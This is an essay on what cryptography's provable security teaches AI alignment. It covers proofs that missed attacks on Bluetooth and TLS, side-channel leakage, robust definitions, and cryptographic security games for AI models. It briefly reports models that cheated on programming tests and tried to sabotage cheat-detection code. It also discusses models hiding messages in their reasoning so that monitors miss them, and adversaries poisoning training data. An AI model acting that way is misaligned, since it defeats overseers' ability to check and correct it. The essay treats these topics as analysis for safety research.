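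He also answered the complaint that people break schemes that have security proofs. One early definition of secure encryption required only that nobody could work out the key from messages and their ciphertexts. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged satisfies this definition perfectly. When people broke schemes that had been proven to meet definitions of this kind, some observers wrongly blamed the proofs instead of the definitions.

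In a later survey, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), Koblitz and Menezes credit proofs with making authors more precise and ruling out whole classes of attack. But they list four places where things can go wrong: the description of the protocol, the definition of the adversary, the assumptions and the proof itself.

Both sides accept that a definition can miss what real attackers do, but they disagree about the remedy, most clearly in the case of side channels. Goldreich's approach calls for a better definition, which Micali and Reyzin tried to supply. Koblitz and Menezes think it hopeless to capture side channels in a formal model and recommend ad hoc countermeasures instead. They ask how anyone could be sure that every real attack leaks less than half of a key. They had already criticised leakage resilience in *Another look at security definitions* (2013), which a journal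 published despite very unfavourable reports from both referees.

Ad hoc countermeasures can interfere with each other, though, as one of their own examples shows. To keep an attacker from learning the digits of a key by timing the program, a programmer can add a dummy multiplication whenever a digit is 0 and discard the result. An attacker who can disturb the chip then disturbs one multiplication at a time. If the output is still correct, that multiplication was a dummy and the digit is 0. A definition that covered both leakage and tampering would have excluded this program.

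The history of leakage models supports Koblitz and Menezes's objection better than their conclusion. Standaert made much the same objection to limits on leakage in bits. But later models set limits on noise instead, which a laboratory can try to measure. The probing model also lets designers find a faulty wire before anyone makes the chip, which is much more than ad hoc countermeasures offer.

### Two proofs that missed an attack

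Two Bluetooth devices agree on a key by exchanging points on an elliptic curve. Each point is a pair of numbers (*x*, *y*), and points combine by a rule that works much like multiplication. Each device combines the other's point with itself a secret number of times, and both arrive at the same result. Each screen then shows a six-digit number calculated from the exchange, and the owner confirms that the two numbers match.

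Lindell published a proof in 2009 that this is secure against an attacker who sits between the devices and changes their messages. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann broke it:

1. The attacker replaces *y* by 0 in both points and leaves *x* alone.
2. The six-digit numbers still match, because Bluetooth calculates them from *x* only.
3. A point with *y* = 0 behaves like −1 in multiplication. Combining it with itself an even number of times gives the neutral element, which many implementations store as zeros.
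4. If both secret numbers are even, which happens a quarter of the time, both devices end up with the key 0.

Lindell's proof used a version of the protocol that calculates the six digits from the whole points, and in that version the screens would almost certainly have differed. Koblitz and Menezes take this as a warning against simplifying a protocol to prove something about it. The case also fits Goldreich's complaint that Koblitz and Menezes themselves trust a slightly altered scheme because the original has a proof.

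The second case is TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. In 2001, Krawczyk proved that its method of combining encryption with an authentication code was secure, and assured users that current implementations were safe. His model left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a standard length. Two years later, Canvel and colleagues recovered parts of messages by sending altered ciphertexts. They used clues such as response time to tell whether the recipient had rejected a ciphertext for bad padding or for a bad authentication code.

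The designers of TLS then made the two kinds of rejection take almost the same time, and thought the remaining difference too small to exploit. In 2011, Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved the new version secure on the assumption that a rejection doesn't reveal its cause, and warned that the proof might not apply otherwise. In 2013, AlFardan and Paterson used the remaining time difference to attack TLS.

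### Dai's question

Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), has described a research method that resembles early cryptography. He proposes a way of training an AI system and then tries to tell a plausible story in which the trained system deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he changes the proposal. Once such stories become hard to find, he can ask why and try to argue that there can't be any. Early cryptographers similarly told stories about how somebody might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at definitions.

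Wei Dai, who had worked in cryptography, asked why this comparison didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic about alignment, as it had made Dai. He also asked what Christiano would do if nobody could be confident in the definitions, assumptions and proofs.

Christiano replied that theorists can usually name the attacks that a proof leaves out. He expected that a layperson with some theoretical background could do so fairly quickly for almost any practical system with a security proof. In his view, the gaps remain mostly because people don't care much about security. He suggested testing this on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, and guessed that people already knew of a material weakness in its published proof. But he conceded that he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases of analyses that were wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

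The 2011 TLS proof fits Christiano's description well, since its authors named the case it didn't cover and one of them later exploited it. Micali and Reyzin's axiom that idle data don't leak also fits. Engineers could immediately see what the axiom excluded, and measurements later showed that some chips violate it.

Other cases fit less well. A theorist could have guessed that a processor's memory system might react to secret data, but it took experiments such as GoFetch to show that Apple's chips did. The gap in the Bluetooth proof lasted nine years, even though Bluetooth is one of the world's most widely used protocols. The false claim in Goldwasser and Rothblum's 2015 paper is the subtle kind of error that Christiano asked about. Their analysis was wrong within its own model, so a list of attacks outside the model would not have exposed the error.

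Identifying an attack also doesn't prevent it. The designers of TLS knew about the time difference but misjudged its size. They could repair the protocol afterwards, but developers might not get the chance to repair a sufficiently dangerous AI system.

But Christiano wouldn't rely on proofs alone. Before using a system whose failure would be catastrophic, he would want to test it on inputs chosen to make it fail, check each important claim separately, and see what happens when the training is as bad in every way as the safety argument allows. Someone could similarly test a leakage theorem by building the worst chip that still meets its assumptions.

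### An adversary one might avoid creating

Christiano also replied that alignment may differ from cryptography because it aims to avoid creating an adversary. Cryptographers can't prevent attackers from existing, but if a programmer's own code starts searching for ingenious ways to kill the programmer, Christiano thinks somebody made an avoidable mistake in designing it.

A critic in the same discussion answered that optimising for almost anything produces such behaviour by default. Another participant pointed out that most *possible* bridges would fall down too, yet real bridges rarely collapse on completion. The critic replied that real bridges stand because somebody knows how to design them, and that nobody can yet do the equivalent for AI. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares the difficulty of building a smarter-than-human AI that doesn't become an adversary with that of defending a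 computer against an intelligent one.

Leakage-resilient cryptography can't settle whether training produces only accidental deviations, because its devices always have attackers. But it does show how milder assumptions can help. Many of its theorems allow leakage functions that no real chip would compute, and Standaert's more realistic assumptions can allow simpler designs. If training produced only accidental deviations, a theory of agents could also use milder assumptions.

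Training is less like a chip's physics than this suggests, because training keeps whatever raises the score. The models that learned to cheat on programming tests also tried to sabotage code for detecting cheats, although nobody had rewarded them for sabotage. A theorem also can't be used to show that training creates no adversary if that is one of its assumptions.

### Definitions that survive optimisation

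John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that researchers need definitions that still work when a powerful optimiser pushes against them. His example is a piece of secure equipment that gives off a radio signal. It isn't enough for the designer to make sure that the signal is uncorrelated with the secret inside.

Suppose the equipment stores a secret bit as two shares, and the strength of the signal is the number of shares that are 1. If the secret is 0, the shares are 00 or 11, so the strength is 0 or 2. If the secret is 1, the shares are 01 or 10, so the strength is always 1. The average strength is 1 in both cases, so the correlation between the secret and the strength is zero, but a single clear reading still reveals the secret.

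But if the *mutual information* between the signal and the secret is zero, no adversary, however clever, can learn anything about the secret from the signal. Wentworth thinks this refutes the common belief that every measure is an imperfect proxy that fails under enough pressure. He hopes to find equally robust definitions of concepts such as goals and agency.

One commenter objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information in a physical device, and that it is practically never exactly zero. Measurements can't establish that it is zero, because any finite sample may be misleading. If two independent fair coins both land heads, heads, tails, their estimated mutual information is about 0.92 bits, although the true value is zero. Another commenter replied that a thick enough lead wall would reduce the signal to any level an engineer needs.

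Wentworth's own answer was that small errors do no harm if they are small *everywhere*. Suppose a proxy *U*′ is within ε of the true utility *U* for every option. Let *x*′ be the option with the highest proxy and *x*\* the one with the highest true utility. Then

$$U(x') \ge U'(x') - \varepsilon \ge U'(x^*) - \varepsilon \ge U(x^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

so the optimiser loses at most 2ε, however hard it searches. Proxies fail when they are accurate in familiar situations and very wrong in others.

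The inequality is correct, but its condition is hard to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues didn't use the inequality for corrupted rewards because the condition failed in all their examples. Mutual information can also be almost zero even if the whole secret occasionally leaks. If a device reveals its whole 128-bit key one time in a million and otherwise reveals nothing, the mutual information is 0.000128 bits, but the maximal leakage is about 108 bits.

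When exactly nothing leaks, both measures are zero and it doesn't matter which one the designer uses. Behind a real lead wall something always leaks, and then it matters a great deal. **Wentworth's argument for robust definitions is therefore better than his example of one.**

A definition also doesn't specify what the designer should apply it to. One commenter noted that the radio signal and the power consumption may each be independent of the key but together reveal it. Another distinguished between overlooking an output, such as vibrations, and failing to see how an adversary could use a known one. A good definition can eliminate the second mistake, but it only helps people look for the first. In a theory of agents, the first mistake would be to leave one of an agent's effects on the world off the list of its actions.

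### How much theory does deep learning allow?

Some AI safety researchers would rather imitate practical information security, where people reduce risk step by step and don't expect airtight guarantees. They agree that cryptography is well suited to proofs, but a proof about an encryption algorithm doesn't keep anyone's private key secret. They also believe that theory has less to offer for deep learning, the training of large neural networks, than for cryptography.

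Their first point is a little out of date, because leakage-resilient cryptographers prove theorems about keeping a key private inside a leaking device. Their second point fits the evidence so far, since rigorous proofs about trained networks cover only tiny networks.

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks a theory of agents needs mathematics and not experiments, because agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a system is made of. Alan Turing worked out what computers can and can't do in 1936 without running experiments. A commenter objects that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise, and that somebody still has to check how far people and existing AI systems behave like the agents in the theory.

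Kocher's timing attack is another reason for caution. The mathematics of computation was correct and applied to every computer, but the keys leaked through properties of particular machines. Altair's approach may be enough to define an ideal agent, but no one can use it to predict how far an implementation will depart from that ideal.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on agent theory for many years, describes three limits of security proofs in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. A security proof depends on an unproven assumption that some problem is hard. Its formal requirements may omit something that matters, and they usually omit side channels. The proof may also contain a mistake. The same limits apply to a proof that an AI system is "friendly", and MIRI expects friendliness to be much harder to specify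 than security.

Recent events illustrate two of these warnings. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discusses an attack that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme based on a newer hard problem. The attack uses only well-known tools and roughly halves the scheme's security in bits. Green also points out that a computer can check a proof written in Lean, but a human expert often has to check that the theorem is stated correctly.

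MIRI nevertheless concludes, "If we prove it correct, it might work", and adds that without a proof it definitely won't. Cryptography doesn't support the second claim. Nobody has proved AES secure by reducing it to a simpler hard problem, yet the full cipher has withstood every serious attack since it became a standard in 2001. People trust it because experts have spent decades trying to break it. Developers of a dangerous AI system may not have decades to test it, or a safe way to let it fail during testing, so MIRI could still be right that such a system won't work without a proof.

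MIRI also cites an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky that applies especially to agents that rewrite themselves. If each of 10,000 rewrites independently has a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong, the agent gets through all of them only about 37% of the time. Risk doesn't accumulate this way in a correct proof, which is as reliable with 10,000 steps as with ten, as long as the axioms are consistent.

But this holds for the agent's program, not for the machine that runs it. In Dziembowski and Faust's theorem, each refresh increases the error bound, so the designer has to choose the share length to suit the number of refreshes. An agent that rewrites itself would need a similar allowance for hardware faults.

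### Cryptographic definitions for AI systems

Some researchers are already carrying cryptographic definitions over to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute wants theoretical limits on how much information an AI system can hide in ordinary text. If a model can hide messages in its written reasoning, people who monitor that reasoning will miss them. The institute asks, for example, whether paraphrasing provably removes such messages. The strongest known methods of hiding messages usually need much deeper computations than a language model performs internally, so it is unclear whether a model could learn these methods.

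This is close to a leakage problem, except that the overseer wants to find the information and the system may be hiding it. But AISI's agenda covers only the text, not hardware or side channels, so a limit on messages hidden in the words wouldn't cover a message hidden in their timing.

In March 2026, Federico Villa, Betül Durak and colleagues proposed a general security game for AI systems. One algorithm learns a model from data, and another uses the model to answer a prompt, along with some context such as a retrieved document. The adversary may be allowed to see the model, change the training data or change the context. A rule φ decides whether an answer is acceptable. If the system gives acceptable answers with probability at least *p* when nobody interferes, the adversary's advantage is

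$$\text{Adv} = \Pr[\text{the answer violates } \varphi] - (1 - p)$$

For example, if *p* is 95% and an adversary can cause unacceptable answers 30% of the time, its advantage is 30 − 5 = 25 percentage points. Mistakes the system makes without an adversary are part of 1 − *p*, so the game subtracts the effects of accidental training artifacts and doesn't limit them.

Villa and colleagues prove that one can divide the work between a system that proposes answers and another that accepts or rejects them according to part of φ. If both are reliable and secure for their own part, so is the combination. They also prove that a strict form of privacy conflicts with usefulness. If nobody can tell from a classifier which of two examples it learned from, the classifier can't learn the difference between a cat and a dog from such examples.

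Their main difficulty is φ, because they find that no algorithm can define what makes an answer correct or useful. If somebody asks when their next meeting is, "after your current one" is true but useless. In Shoup's game, by contrast, the challenger knows the result of the coin toss and can immediately check the adversary's guess. The proof for ElGamal needs this check, because it uses the adversary's success to tell γˣʸ from a random element. A proof of this kind won't work if nobody can compute whether the adversary has won. Theorems like the one about combining two systems remain possible, since they only relate one unknown probability to another. A narrower rule, such as a maximum dose for an infusion pump, would also avoid the problem.

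The game also leaves out the implementation. An adversary can see every parameter of the model but can't measure how long an answer takes. In the game, the answer depends only on the prompt, the context and the model, but on the server that He and colleagues tested, it also depended on how many other requests were in the batch.
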